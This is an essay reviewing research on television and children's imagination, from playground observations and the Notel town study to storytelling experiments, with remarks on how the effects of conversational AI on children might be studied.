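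Children had plenty of other people's stories before television, too. American children in the 1920s acted out films and improvised the costumes. British adults who had been at school in the 1950s and 1960s also remembered games based on films and early television when Jackie Marsh and Julia Bishop interviewed them for *Changing Play* (2014). A true baseline, from children who knew no mass-produced stories, would have to come from much earlier, when nobody was recording how children played.

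### Children who rewrote the heroes

Anne Haas Dyson, an American researcher who studies how children learn to write, observed a classroom in a San Francisco Bay area school whose pupils came from different racial and social backgrounds. *Cultural Constellations and Childhood Identities* describes how the children, aged about seven to nine, could write a story and then choose classmates to act it out. Many wrote about the Ninja Turtles or the X-Men, both teams of cartoon superheroes.

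The children kept the names, the powers and the battle between good and evil. They argued about who got to be what. Girls objected when boys wrote stories that gave them no part, or only a part as someone to rescue, and some girls wrote heroines of their own. The children also mixed in the Greek gods the class was studying. Dyson could follow a story from the page to the performance and the quarrel afterwards, and then see what the next child wrote, so she knew which changes the children had made and often why.

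This is good evidence that children can rework a script, but the classroom was unusual. The teacher allowed superhero stories, and the children performed them for an audience that complained. A girl who wants a better part has a reason to change the story that a boy playing Rangers with three like-minded friends lacks. Dyson's findings may reflect the effect of arguing with classmates as much as the effect of television.

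Between 2009 and 2011, Jackie Marsh, Andrew Burn, Rebekah Willett and colleagues studied play that no teacher had set up, in the playgrounds of two primary schools, one in Sheffield and one in London. They watched and filmed games over many months, interviewed the children and gave some of them cameras. Some Sheffield children played *The Jeremy Kyle Show*, a daytime programme in which the host confronted guests about their family quarrels. The children kept the format but made up the quarrels, and they overacted so heavily that Marsh and Bishop interpreted the game as a parody. Willett described children playing pretend families that included superheroes and witches as well as naughty mothers.

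To decide what children had borrowed, the researchers could compare the films of play with the programmes and ask the players. They also knew the collections of Iona and Peter Opie, who had recorded British children's games and rhymes since the 1950s. One of the Opies' examples shows that borrowing can be complicated. Early in 1956, a song about the frontiersman Davy Crockett, from a Disney television series, became a hit in Britain. Within months, children all over the country were singing rude versions in which Davy was born on a table top in a café. The parody was inventive, but most of the children who sang it had learned it from another child rather than making it up.

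For *Media and the Make-Believe Worlds of Children* (2005), Maya Götz, Dafna Lemish, Amy Aidman and Hyesung Moon asked nearly 200 children aged about eight to ten in Germany, Israel, South Korea and the United States to listen to music, imagine a journey to a land of their own, then draw and explain it. They also interviewed the children about their lives, their favourite media and where their ideas had come from. The researchers found many traces of television, films, books and games, but the children had usually borrowed a character, a place or an object, and seldom a whole plot. They used what they borrowed to express wishes of their own, such as being strong or living peacefully among animals.

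The interviews helped greatly, because a researcher can't always tell when a palace in an eight-year-old's drawing comes from a cartoon. But the researchers had also asked the children to invent a world, and had given them music and time to think. The same children might not have done so unprompted at break time.

### Stories in which little changed

Teresa Belton (2001), however, studied stories that children aged 10 to 12 had written and told, and found little evidence in *Television and imagination* that they transformed ideas from television and videos. Klein, in *Doing nothing creatively*, reports that there were more than 400 written stories. Imitations of screen crime, violence and adventure were fairly common. The most imaginative stories drew on the children's own experiences and had little or nothing to do with what they had watched.

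Belton found that few of the stories used unfamiliar places or situations that the children had seen on television, which doesn't fit well with the stimulation hypothesis. She suggested that images on a screen may differ from both real experiences and the pictures children form in their own minds, and so may play a different part in invention. On that view, Vygotsky was right that imagination depends on experience, but seeing a harbour on television contributes less to a child's imagination than seeing a real one.

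Television's influence is harder to recognize when children transform what they watched than when they copy it. Suppose a boy sees a television drama about a lighthouse keeper who has gone strange from loneliness. A month later he writes about a school caretaker who talks to the chairs during the summer holidays. A reader would probably think the story came from his real life, since he knows a school caretaker. If he had written about a policeman in a car chase, the reader would have recognized the influence of television at once. A researcher who works from the text will therefore miss much of the transformation, even while finding most of the copying. Belton studied 36 of the children in detail, which must have helped, but the boy may have forgotten the drama that gave him the idea.

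There were also many dull stories, and Klein mentions the possibility that passive viewing had made low mental effort a habit. That may be true, but children of that age have other reasons to write dull stories for an adult, such as wanting to finish or believing that adults prefer them.

### Why the observers disagree

The observers studied children of very different ages. Most of the teachers' reports were about young children in free play, while Dyson and Götz studied children of seven to ten. If imitation is the first form of imagination, as Piaget thought, a child who repeats a karate chop at four could go on to parody a talk show at eight. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Belton studied the oldest children and found the least reworking. Her children were writing stories, so they had no playmates insisting on particular roles.

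People also tend to report what strikes them. A teacher filling in a questionnaire about Power Rangers remembers the injuries, and a researcher who spends a year in a playground is more likely to describe a game based on a talk show than boys repeating the same kick every day. We can't learn from either kind of report how often children copy what they see on television and how often they rework it, unless the observer chose the times and children in advance and wrote down everything.

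Two observers of the same game can disagree about how much of it came from television, depending on what they count. Suppose three children play Captain Rusk, a television fox with an aeroplane. The aeroplane has a cold, so the penguin puts it to bed under a coat, and Rusk has to read it a story. An observer who lists the characters will find that all of them came from television. One who compares the plot with the episode, in which Rusk rescued the penguin from an iceberg, will find that the children made up nearly all of it. But children who call themselves knights may act out Rusk's rescue step by step, and an observer who lists only the characters will miss the copying.

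An observer who knows the family might object that the children didn't make up the bedtime either, because one of them had a cold last week and a parent put her to bed and read to her. Children copy family life constantly. A game of house can be as repetitive as any cartoon fight, but adults seldom complain about it, perhaps because it isn't violent. A fair test would therefore compare television games with the same children's other games, and count borrowings from books, parents and friends as strictly as borrowings from television. Guddemi came closest to making this comparison, and her result favours the critics.

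Van der Voort and Valkenburg (1994) were more cautious in *Television's Impact on Fantasy Play*, a review of research on television and make-believe. According to Shin, they concluded from the observational studies that one can't call play based on television either more or less creative than other play. They wanted researchers to measure the quality of such play as well as note where its themes came from.

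Even with better measures, observers couldn't tell how children would have played without television. Careful observers can establish what children play, which parts came from a programme and who changed them. One well-documented game is enough to refute the claim that children can only copy television. But if a six-year-old plays Power Rangers for the whole of break and invents two new villains, an observer can't tell what he would have done without the programme. He might have invented an entire kingdom, or he might have spent the time queuing for the swing. The same limit applies to observing a child play with a talking AI toy.

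When a child who watches less television plays more inventively than a classmate who watches more, their families may explain the difference. In Belton's study, the children who seemed most imaginative appeared to come from warm families who talked to each other, and such families may also have more to do in the evening than watch television. *Toys as Media*, an essay on the war-toy debate, cites earlier findings that television's effects on play varied with how much the family supported make-believe. To separate the effects of television from those of the family, researchers need to know what the same children were like before television arrived, or to find similar children who did without it.

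## Comparisons over years: towns, cohorts and heavy viewers

In 1973 one small town in British Columbia still had no television reception because the signal didn't reach its valley, not because its families had chosen to do without. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia, led by Tannis MacBeth Williams, learned that reception was coming and tested the town's children before it arrived. The children scored higher than children elsewhere on one test of creative imagination, but two years later they no longer did. This is still the strongest field evidence that television can reduce any part of children's imagination.

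### The town that got television late

The researchers called the town Notel and compared it with two others, Unitel and Multitel. *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978) describes both. Unitel received one channel, from the Canadian public broadcaster CBC, in both 1973 and 1975. Multitel received CBC and the three big American networks. Notel got CBC soon after the first tests.

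Linda Harrison tested the children's creative imagination, and she and Williams published the results as a book chapter in 1986. Her first report, *The relationship of television viewing to creativity and intelligence* (Harrison, 1974), covers 160 children in grades four and seven, mostly between 9 and 13. They took the Alternative Uses Test and Pattern Meanings, in which a child lists everything an abstract drawing might be. They also took two parts of a standard intelligence test, one on vocabulary and one on copying patterns with blocks. Notel's children scored clearly higher than children who had grown up with television when the prompts were words, but there was no clear difference when the prompts were drawings.

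The second round came two years and four months after the first. Harrison retested children from the first round and added new fourth- and seventh-graders in every town, which brought the total to 443. The new children let her compare the fourth-graders of 1975 directly with those of 1973, whereas the retested children were older and had seen the tests before. Harrison (1977) concludes in *The relationship between television viewing and school children's performance* that television lowered scores on the Alternative Uses Test but had no effect on Pattern Meanings. Williams said in the Los Angeles Times' *Surprising Findings on Kids and TV* (1988) that Notel's children had dropped to the level of children in the towns that already had television.

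The vocabulary scores show why the second round was needed. Harrison found no relation between television and vocabulary across both rounds, but the 1973 scores alone could have suggested that television was teaching children words, because those with television had the better vocabularies. If the lead on the Alternative Uses Test had been another accidental difference between towns, it should have survived the arrival of television. The other two towns also help to rule out causes that affected the whole province, such as a new curriculum, because these should have lowered scores there too.

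The comparison can't rule out causes peculiar to Notel. The town that got television wasn't chosen at random, and although 443 children took part, only one town went from having no television to having some. If a teacher who loved guessing games had left Notel in 1974, scores might have fallen similarly. Testing ten more towns would have helped with this problem, which more children from the same three towns wouldn't have solved.

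The scores also measure how many ideas children had, not how original they were. If a Notel child thought of eight uses for a towel in 1973 and a similar child thought of six in 1975, the two missing uses could have been original, such as a cape and a bed for a snail, or ordinary, such as drying hands and drying dishes. Children who have more ideas usually have more unusual ones, so the loss probably included some originality, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

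Only one of the two tests showed an effect, which is also odd. The visualization hypothesis may explain this, because a child who hears the word "towel" has to picture one, while a child taking Pattern Meanings has a drawing to look at. But this explanation came after the results, and someone could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that television harms performance on tests with pictures. When researchers use several tests, a difference like this could also be due to chance.

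Williams also told the Los Angeles Times that adults in Notel solved creative thinking problems faster than adults in the other towns, and kept trying for longer when they failed. Many of these adults had grown up before television existed, so lack of practice in childhood can't fully explain the difference. But this was a difference between towns, and the vocabulary scores are a reason to be cautious about such differences.

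The same newspaper article was mainly about a review that seemed to point the other way. In the review, written for the US Department of Education, Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins covered nearly all the research on television and children's thinking, including comparisons of towns. They found little support for the belief that television seriously harms school achievement. The two conclusions are compatible, because a child could think of two fewer uses for a towel and still do as well at arithmetic.

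### English children with and without a set

Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958), in *Television and the Child*, had found no loss of imagination in England. When the BBC suggested the study in 1954, about three million of the country's fifteen million homes had a television. The researchers tested 4,500 children aged 10 to 11 and 13 to 14 in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They matched 1,854 of these children in pairs, one with television at home and one without, of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class, and from the same classroom where possible. Teachers rated each child as unusually imaginative, moderately imaginative or unimaginative, and the ratings were the same for both groups.

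In a separate opinion survey, a quarter of teachers believed television made children more passive. But when teachers rated individual pupils for initiative, viewers and non-viewers again got identical ratings. This is a reason to be careful with teachers' general impressions of television's effects, including the complaints about Power Rangers forty years later.

Valkenburg and van der Voort's 1994 review gave the result on imagination little weight because it depended on teachers' ratings. The scale had only three steps, and a teacher would probably call a pupil moderately imaginative whether the pupil could think of six uses for a towel or eight, so the scale could easily have missed a loss as big as Notel's. Teachers may also mistake cleverness for imagination. If they do, pairing children by intelligence would have made the ratings nearly equal regardless of television's effect.

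Pairing children from the same classroom has a drawback too, because it misses any effect that spreads from child to child. If Captain Rusk is on television on Monday, the whole playground may be playing Captain Rusk on Tuesday, including children who have never seen him. Himmelweit and colleagues left out non-viewers who regularly watched at friends' houses, but the remaining non-viewers could still be influenced by friends who watched. A comparison between towns picks up this kind of effect.

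Critics of the study tend to overlook one of its strengths, a check on whether families who bought a television early already differed from the rest. The opening of a transmitter in Norwich made this possible. The researchers tested 2,200 children there when hardly any family had a set. A year later they compared children whose families had since bought one with matched children whose families had not, 370 children in all. The future viewers were already going to Sunday school less often before the set arrived. The main survey had found the same difference between viewers and other children, and there it looked like an effect of television.

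The Norwich children whose families were about to buy a set also read more comics than the others. Himmelweit and colleagues concluded that early buyers were the families that most needed ready-made entertainment. If so, we might expect their children to have been slightly less imaginative from the start, and to look worse than non-viewers even if television had no effect. They didn't look worse, which makes a large harmful effect less likely, but such coarse ratings provide little evidence about a small one.

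The children in these cities watched for just under two hours a day. They found the time mostly by cutting down on the cinema and the radio, which were also ready-made entertainment, and kept up their hobbies and play. But they also spent less time casually with other children and less time doing nothing in particular. Himmelweit and colleagues distinguished bored loafing from a healthy idleness in which children fall back on their own resources, but couldn't tell which had declined. Teresa Belton later argued that television fills the boredom in which children start to daydream, and her argument depends on which kind it was.

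### Heavy viewers

Most research on television and imagination has been simpler than either of these projects. Researchers ask how much each child watches, test the child's imagination, and check whether the two are correlated. By the 1990s nearly every home had a television, so researchers could only compare children who watched a lot with children who watched less.

Each of these studies is weak on its own. Himmelweit and colleagues found that intelligence was the best predictor of how much television children watched, with brighter children watching less. If brighter children also do better on creativity tests, heavy viewers will score lower even if television has no effect on them. Better studies therefore compare children of similar intelligence and background. Valkenburg and van der Voort found that about half of the studies that controlled for other causes in this way still showed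 a negative link between television and creative imagination, and none showed a positive one.

If television and creative imagination were unrelated, a few studies would still find a link by chance, and those links should be positive about as often as negative. None of these studies found a positive link, which suggests that the negative link is real. Television may not be the cause, though, because the studies may all have left out the same factor. For example, few researchers can measure whether anyone at home has time to talk to the child in the evening. Counting studies also doesn't show how large the link is. *The influence of television, video games, and the internet on children's creativity* reached a similar conclusion in 2013, but more studies of this kind can't settle the direction of cause and effect.

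In the English survey, Himmelweit and colleagues found that the 30% of children in each age group who watched most had less initiative than occasional viewers. They were also insecure and uneasy with other children, and their teachers often called them shy. Children who had no television but went to the cinema very often showed the same insecurity. The researchers concluded that these traits were more likely to cause heavy viewing than to result from it, although so much viewing could make matters worse. If a survey finds poor imagination among children who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day, it will likewise be hard to tell whether heavy use is the cause or the result.

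### Following the same children

Television might reduce children's imagination, unimaginative children might be drawn to television, or both might be true. Researchers can help distinguish these possibilities by measuring viewing and imagination, then measuring both again after some time. If television reduces imagination, then among children who start out equally imaginative, those who watch more should score lower later. If unimaginative children are drawn to television, then among children who start out watching the same amount, the less imaginative should end up watching more.

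Jerome and Dorothy Singer followed a group of American children for five years, from preschool into elementary school. Those who had watched a lot of television when they were small tended to be less imaginative later, as the reduction hypothesis predicts. But the children's family life also predicted their imagination. A father who loses his job, for example, may put the television on more and play with his children less for years. Early viewing would then predict later imagination without having changed it.

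A Dutch study measured a different outcome, what children daydreamed about, and got a different answer. *The influence of television on children's fantasy styles* (Valkenburg, Vooijs and colleagues, 1992) reanalysed data on 354 children surveyed in grades two and four and again two years later. Children who watched more non-violent children's programmes later had more pleasant, vivid daydreams, and those who watched more violent programmes had more daydreams about aggression and heroism. Television viewing was unrelated to unhappy daydreams. The children's earlier daydreams didn't predict how much they watched later, which makes it less likely that daydreamers had sought out the programmes.

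This is some of the best support for the stimulation hypothesis, since television seems to have encouraged two kinds of fantasy and suppressed none. But the daydreams matched the programmes, and a boy who watches heroes fight and then daydreams about it may be inventing new adventures or replaying an episode. The survey recorded the type of daydream but not its originality, so both sides can cite the result as support.

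Valkenburg and van der Voort then ran a one-year study, *The influence of television on children's daydreaming styles* (1995). *Preschool screen-media usage predicts mental imagery two years later* (Suggate and Martzog, 2021) reports that the study found television changed what children daydreamed about and made them daydream less. There is more support for the effect on content than for the effect on amount.

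### Screen time and mental imagery

None of these studies measured mental imagery, which television weakens according to the visualization hypothesis. Sebastian Suggate and Philipp Martzog tried to measure it in a 2020 study that followed 266 children in Germany for a year. They asked questions such as whether a nail or a pin is more pointed, which children are supposed to answer by picturing both. Children with more screen time did worse a year later. This held both for television and for devices that need input from the child, such as tablets and games consoles.

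Their second study covered two years. It began with 153 children, but the first Covid lockdown closed schools before the researchers could test 44 of them again. The remaining 109 were nearly five on average when their parents reported their screen time, and nearly seven when they took the imagery tests. The children heard questions through headphones, such as whether a trumpet or a violin is shinier, and hit a large buzzer to answer. Those with more screen time answered more slowly but were right just as often.

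This result is weaker support for Suggate and Martzog's earlier findings than they suggest. In the first study, more screen time went with less accurate answers, but in the second it went only with slower ones. Screen time made no difference in a further task, where children combined shapes in their heads, such as a triangle and a square into a house. The plain correlation between screen time and speed of answering was 0.04, practically zero. A link appeared only in a statistical model that adjusted for the children's vocabulary, working memory, home language and several aspects of their media use. Such adjustments can reveal a real effect that other differences had hidden, but results that depend on them are fragile.

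The children also took the imagery tests only at the end, so we can't tell whether those with more screen time had become slower or had always been slower. The parents' reports of screen time are uncertain too. The researchers showed the children pictures of characters from films and series, and the number they knew was unrelated to the viewing their parents had reported.

The researchers expected screens to do more harm to imagined touch than to imagined sight, since screens offer nothing to feel, but the links were about equal. Also contrary to their expectations, devices that need input from the child had a stronger link with slow answers than television did. If that holds up, it counts against the idea that interaction protects the imagination. But the children used such devices for only about forty minutes a day on average, and in 2017 hardly any device could have made up a story with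 them. Choosing the shinier instrument, as the test required, is also very different from inventing a character.

### Children then and now

Another approach is to give the same test to children of the same age in different decades. Two articles published in 2011 did this for American children and came to opposite conclusions.

Sandra Russ and Jessica Dillon combined 14 studies of pretend play from 1985 to 2008. In each, children aged about 6 to 10 had five minutes to play with two puppets and some blocks, and researchers scored a recording of the play. Imagination scores rose over the two decades, and the children's stories remained as well organised. Kyung Hee Kim analysed more than 270,000 scores on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. In one task, people turn simple shapes into pictures and get credit for how many ideas they have and how rare those ideas are. Kim found that scores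 had fallen since 1990, most of all among the youngest schoolchildren, even though intelligence test scores kept rising.

One result concerns play and the other mostly concerns ideas for drawings, so they don't directly contradict each other. A child might be better than her mother was at making up a quarrel between two puppets but worse at thinking of ways to use an oval in a drawing. Still, anyone who cites one result as proof of a general rise or fall in children's imagination has to explain why the other shows the opposite trend.

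Russ and Dillon's studies came from a single research group and used samples that were mostly small and were not chosen to represent the country. The people who scored play in 2008 may also have been more generous than those who scored it in 1985, even with the same instructions. Five minutes of play with puppets provided by an adult can't show how often children pretend at home, so children might be playing as well as ever but doing it less.

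Kim had far more scores, but that doesn't make samples from different decades comparable. Children who are used to tests with one right answer may treat a creativity test the same way and stop early. Which answers are rare also changes over time. A drawing of a mobile phone would have been very unusual in 1974 but was common by 2008, so the scores depend on how up to date the list of common answers is.

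Even if both trends are real, they are weak evidence about television. Most American homes had a set by the late 1950s, but according to Kim, scores didn't start to fall until about 1990. Video games, the internet, homework and family size also changed in the same period. Comparing children's stories from 2019 with stories from 2026 and attributing the difference to AI would have the same problem, since the children of 2026 also lived through the pandemic.

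### What a study of AI would need

An AI version of the three-town study would need a town where conversational AI hadn't arrived, two where it had, and tests before and after. It should improve on the original by scoring how rare children's ideas are as well as how many they have, having children tell stories alone, and measuring how alike the stories in each town are. Measuring this similarity matters more for AI than it did for television.

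The hard part of comparing towns is finding one without the technology, and television researchers had this trouble surprisingly early. *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (Schramm, 1961) reports on ten communities in the United States and Canada. The research extended to Canada because the researchers couldn't find an American town without television to use as a comparison. Himmelweit and colleagues wrote that if their own study had waited much longer, "it would not have been possible to do it at all". When computers were entering classrooms, *The Computer as Educator* (1986) drew a similar lesson from television and called for background research before computers were everywhere in schools.

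Researchers studying AI are starting later, since most American children aged 9 to 12 have already used a chatbot. AI reaches any home with an internet connection, so a valley can't block it as one blocked television in Notel, and a town without a connection would differ from others in many other ways. Families and schools that avoid AI can't stand in for Notel, because they chose to avoid it, often out of concern for the abilities a researcher would want to test. Their children also have friends who use it and teachers who may plan lessons with it.

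The technology can also change during a long study. Himmelweit and colleagues admitted that their data were slightly "out of date even before they were tabulated", because a second channel had opened in the meantime. This turned out to matter little, since children with two channels watched for about as long as children with one. An AI company can replace the model behind a story app overnight, and the children's stories might change as a result. A two-year study would have to record which model each child was using and when.

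No published study appears to have followed children's imagination for several years as the children took up conversational AI. ChatGPT came out only about four years ago, in late 2022, so a long study would have had to start almost immediately.

Researchers could still do something similar on a smaller scale. *Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) studied test scores using the staggered arrival of television across the United States. It compared children of different ages in the same area, who had grown up with different amounts of television, so it didn't need an area that never got it. A school district could allow the same kind of comparison by introducing a story app in half its schools this year and the other half next year. If it drew lots to decide which schools went first, the evidence would be better than Notel's in that respect. The study would measure the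 effect of one app on top of whatever AI the children already used, which is narrower than the effect of AI on childhood.

Four-year-olds may offer the best remaining chance to measure children's imagination before they use conversational AI. Most can't type, and many have never made up a story with a machine. A researcher who recorded their stories and play now, and returned every year, would know what each child was like before getting a talking AI toy. Parents would still decide which children got one, unless the researcher gave toys to some families at random and asked the others to wait.

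## Experiments with television stories

Experimenters choose at random which children see a programme, so differences between the children's families should roughly balance out. Other research lacks this safeguard, because the Canadian town that got television last was not chosen at random, and parents decide how much their own children watch. But experiments are short, since few parents would let a psychologist control the family television for years. Most experimenters showed children one short programme and tested soon afterwards what they could invent.

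### A cartoon, a dot game and four Smurfs

In a 1990 experiment, Greenfield and colleagues tested the effects of a Smurf cartoon and Smurf toys, both separately and together. They recruited 55 pairs of first- and second-graders, roughly six to eight years old, at a public school in Los Angeles. Each pair made up its stories together because children in pilot tests had talked more freely with a partner.

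Each pair told a story with four small toys, spent ten minutes on something else, and then told another story with the same toys. Chance decided which of three conditions a pair was in:

- Smurf toys, with a Smurf cartoon between the two stories
- Smurf toys, with a game of connect-the-dots between the two stories
- troll toys, which had nothing to do with the cartoon, with the Smurf cartoon between the two stories

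Coders then searched transcripts for everything the children had added to the toys, such as characters, places, actions and feelings. Calling a Smurf "Baby Smurf" didn't count, but calling it a bunny rabbit did. They also compared the additions in the second story with the cartoon or the game, and classed them as imitative or creative.

In the first stories, told before anyone had watched anything, pairs with Smurfs added about as much as pairs with trolls. The researchers had expected toys from a television programme to dampen these stories. The result is mildly reassuring for parents who complain that programmes fix what each toy can do, although these Smurfs were identical and carried nothing, so none had a particular role.

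The second stories did differ. The table shows the average share of characters that were creative and the average number of feelings and other states that the children mentioned.

| Between the stories, and toys | Creative characters, first grade | Creative characters, second grade | Feelings and states, first grade | Feelings and states, second grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon, Smurfs | 30% | 85% | 4.4 | 5.1 |
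| Cartoon, trolls | 90% | 80% | 4.7 | 8.8 |
| Dot game, Smurfs | 100% | 88% | 1.8 | 15.6 |

First-graders who watched the cartoon and then played with Smurfs invented only 30% of their characters, while those who watched it and then played with trolls invented 90%. So the cartoon had much more influence on children who were playing with toys of its heroes. The 100% figure for children who played a dot game first is a less useful comparison, because a dot game has hardly any characters to borrow.

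Second-graders showed no such effect on characters, but they did borrow scenery. After the cartoon with Smurfs, 70% of the objects and places in their stories were creative, compared with 100% after the dot game. The cartoon did not shorten either age group's stories.

All of these percentages come from very few children. Six pairs of first-graders were dropped from the analysis because their stories had nothing to score in at least one category. That left seven pairs for the 30% figure, nine for the 90% and six for the 100%. The reported spread among the seven pairs is so wide that they could average 30% only if two pairs invented about 80% or more of their characters and the other five invented hardly any. The second-graders' 88% after the dot game must come from seven pairs who scored 100% and one who scored zero. Without that one pair, the figure would have been 100%.

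Feelings showed the opposite age pattern. First-graders mentioned more feelings after the cartoon than after the game, and second-graders mentioned fewer. Thoughts and speech partly showed the same pattern, which led the researchers to suggest that television helps with skills that are just emerging. But it was statistically significant only when they analysed the three measures together. The second-graders' average of 15.6 feelings after the dot game had a standard deviation of 18.5, which a couple of very emotional stories could produce. The coders also couldn't tell borrowed speech from invented speech, so some of the first-graders' extra dialogue may have come from the cartoon.

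The coders also knew which pairs had watched the cartoon, since they had to compare those stories with it. A coder who expects borrowing may well see it in doubtful cases. A better design would have had the coders compare every story with the cartoon, including those told after the dot game, without knowing which children had watched it. This would also have shown how often stories match the cartoon by chance, since a detail such as a forest can appear in any child's story.

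The 30% may have a simpler explanation. When an adult shows a six-year-old a story about Smurfs, hands over some Smurfs and asks for a story, the child could reasonably think the adult wants the same one again. Older children may be better at guessing that the adult wants something new, which would explain why second-graders borrowed fewer characters even if they were no more imaginative.

Greenfield and colleagues suggest that television changes the source of children's imagination more than its amount, and the unchanged length of the stories fits this. They quote a pair who had played the dot game and then told a story about parties, new clothes, fishing, and bicycles for catching a thief, all of which the researchers recognised as the life of children in Los Angeles. But they also concluded that the cartoon and its matching toys together inhibited creative imagination, and said this could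 be an argument for getting rid of both. *Toys as Media* likewise cites the experiment as evidence that a toy-based programme reduced creative storytelling. The characters in the first-graders' stories support this conclusion much better than those in the second-graders' stories.

### The same story with and without pictures

The dot game had neither a plot nor pictures, so the Smurf experiment can't show whether the cartoon's plot or its pictures affected the children. To test whether ready-made pictures cause the harm, other researchers gave some children a story on video and others the same story without pictures, on audiotape or in print.

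*Radio vs. Television* (Greenfield and Beagles-Roos, 1988) compared audio and video versions of stories with 192 children from first to fourth grade in Los Angeles County. Half were black and half white, and half were working-class and half middle-class. The stories came from two animated films with narrators, and the audio version of each was its soundtrack. *A Story, a Story* retells an African folktale in which Ananse, the Spider man, must capture a leopard, a hornet and a fairy to win the Sky God's stories. *Strega Nona* is about a young man who gets into trouble with a witch's magic pasta pot. Each child watched one story and listened to the other about a week before or after. The tape stopped just before the end, and an adult asked the child what would happen next.

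After listening, children invented an average of 11.3 events, used 108 new words and repeated 8 words from the story. After watching, they invented 9.5 events, used 89 new words and repeated 20 words from the story. These are counts rather than percentages, so the viewers both borrowed more than twice as much and invented about a sixth less. There was no reliable difference in dialogue, feelings or settings.

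The researchers randomly picked two children's endings to *A Story, a Story* from one fourth-grade class. A child who had watched the story said that Ananse would give the stories to all the children, whose parents would read them and pass them down the generations. In the ending by a child who had only listened, the town displayed the books, perhaps in the city hall, until they were worn and torn, and the townspeople thanked Ananse, who was proud. Both children went beyond the story, to different degrees.

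The advantage of listening wasn't consistent. It appeared in the number of events and new words for *Strega Nona* but not for *A Story, a Story*, and most of the measures that showed it did so among white children but not black children. Differences between groups of children were also much larger than the difference between video and audio. Working-class children invented 14.2 events and middle-class children 6.6. The researchers had suspected the reverse, because earlier surveys had found that working-class families watched more television.

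In the story-ending task, black children invented 6.0 events and white children 14.8, but the difference probably reflects the task more than the children's imagination. In a companion experiment, other children from the same kinds of schools retold whole stories, and the black children added about twice as many new statements as the white children. If the story-ending task drew out so little of what black children could invent, it could easily have missed an effect of pictures on them.

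Several smaller or earlier experiments also found more imagination after stories without pictures. Meline's *Does the Medium Matter?* (1976) compared video with audio and print, and according to Greenfield and colleagues, it found fewer creative responses and more recall after video. Laurene Meringoff, Martha Vibbert and others also reported less imagination after television, in research that included children's drawings. An earlier experiment by Greenfield, Farrar and Beagles-Roos (1986) found the same with white middle-class children who completed stories aloud.

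Runco and Pezdek (1984), however, found no difference in creativity between television and radio. Greenfield and Beagles-Roos replied that the task had produced few creative responses in either group, which left little room for a difference. The criticism is fair, but it is easier to find fault with a test after an unwelcome result. Greenfield and Beagles-Roos's own experiment found no difference for many of the children or for one of the two stories on some measures, so Runco and Pezdek's null result is hardly surprising.

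One effect in the 1988 experiment was still present a week later. Some children heard an audio story first and watched a film the following week, while others began with a film and then heard an audio story. In the second session, the children who had started with audio invented more after the film than the other group did after the audio story. The researchers took this as a sign that radio encourages imagination and television depresses it, even when children use the other medium next. They suggested that a similar result for memory arose because television gets children used to making little effort and radio gets them used to making more.

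The children may also have remembered how they had answered the adult the first time and done the same again, for example by telling another long ending. The older children were far less likely to repeat the original story in the second session than in the first, and the researchers thought these children had become more willing to invent once they knew the task. This makes it more plausible that some of the first-graders who copied the Smurf cartoon had misunderstood what the adult wanted.

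### Missing pictures or missing information

In their review for the US Department of Education, Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins questioned the popular belief that television lessens imagination (Walsh, 1988, *Key Beliefs About TV's Ill Effects Remain Unproven, Study Finds*). They objected to the comparisons of video and audio because the listeners simply had more gaps to fill.

Suppose a film shows a fountain in the village square that the narrator never mentions. If a child who watched the film and a child who only heard the narration make up identical endings that include the fountain, the listener scores higher because only the listener invented it, even if both children are equally imaginative. Drawings are especially open to this objection, because a listener who draws a witch has to make up her nose, hat and shoes, which the viewer has already seen.

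A related objection is that listeners remember less of the story and make things up to cover what they have forgotten. Greenfield and Beagles-Roos had already tried to answer this objection with a companion experiment, in which 192 other children watched or heard the same stories to the end and then retold them to an adult who had been out of the room. The listeners did remember less, recalling an average of 7.4 main points to the viewers' 9.0. But both groups added almost the same number of new statements, about 5.7 on average. If forgetting led children to invent, the listeners should have added more.

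The researchers also pointed out that the listeners' endings made sense. The endings used characters and places from the story and continued its events, which children who had lost track of the plot could hardly have done.

These replies deal with forgetting better than with missing information. A child retelling a story is trying to get it right, and may hold back inventions they would offer freely if an adult asked for an ending. The fountain would also be a sensible addition to the story, so coherent endings don't rule out gap-filling. But missing visual information can't easily explain why listeners made up more events. A town that displays its books until they fall apart is a new turn in the plot, and it would still have counted as new if the child had seen the earlier pictures.

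A better test would add a group that hears the soundtrack with a description of everything on the screen, like those broadcasters provide for blind viewers. If this group still invented more than the viewers, the pictures themselves would be the cause. A silent film allows the opposite test, because it supplies the pictures without the words. Children should invent little after a silent film if pictures suppress invention, but a good deal if gaps encourage it. Kerns (1981) used a silent film in this kind of comparison. The article's title calls television "a bisensory bombardment", which attributes the effect to sound and pictures together rather than to pictures alone.

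Even if Anderson and Collins were right, the gaps would matter. Listening would have given the children more to imagine without making them more imaginative. Greenfield and Beagles-Roos found something similar when they asked children to explain their guesses about the stories. Listeners drew on their own experience, opinions and general knowledge an average of 2.3 times, compared with 1.7 for viewers. On this account, a talking app could leave as few gaps as a film if it described the giant's beard, boots and bad temper before the child had thought about them.

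### A quarter of an hour of Postman Pat

In 2015 Sarah Rose, a developmental psychologist at Staffordshire University in England, tested a much younger group, 60 three-year-olds. Some watched an episode of *Postman Pat*, a British children's series about a village postman, while others played with books and jigsaws. According to Nursery World's *New research to measure effect of TV on children's creativity*, Rose chose the series because its pace had changed over the years while its storylines had stayed much the same. This let her compare slow and fast episodes with similar stories.

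Three-year-olds are too young for most creativity tests, so Rose used an "unusual box" (Staffordshire University, *Does television affect young children's creativity?*, 2015). It had ledges, loops and holes on the outside and a stairway inside. The researchers gave the children some unfamiliar objects to use with the box and recorded the different things they did with them. Like the Alternative Uses Test, this gives one score for the number of ideas and another for their originality, but the child doesn't have to speak.

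Television made very little difference to the number of ideas children had, but their ideas were less original straight after viewing. According to Teachwire's *Turn On, Tune Out*, this effect seemed to disappear after a short time. Slow episodes were no better than fast ones, which is evidence against the idea that rapid pacing does the harm, at least for a single episode. Anderson and Collins had come across a similar result for concentration. In an experiment that Walsh describes, five-year-olds watched either fast or slow segments of *Sesame Street*, and both groups then persevered equally well with puzzles.

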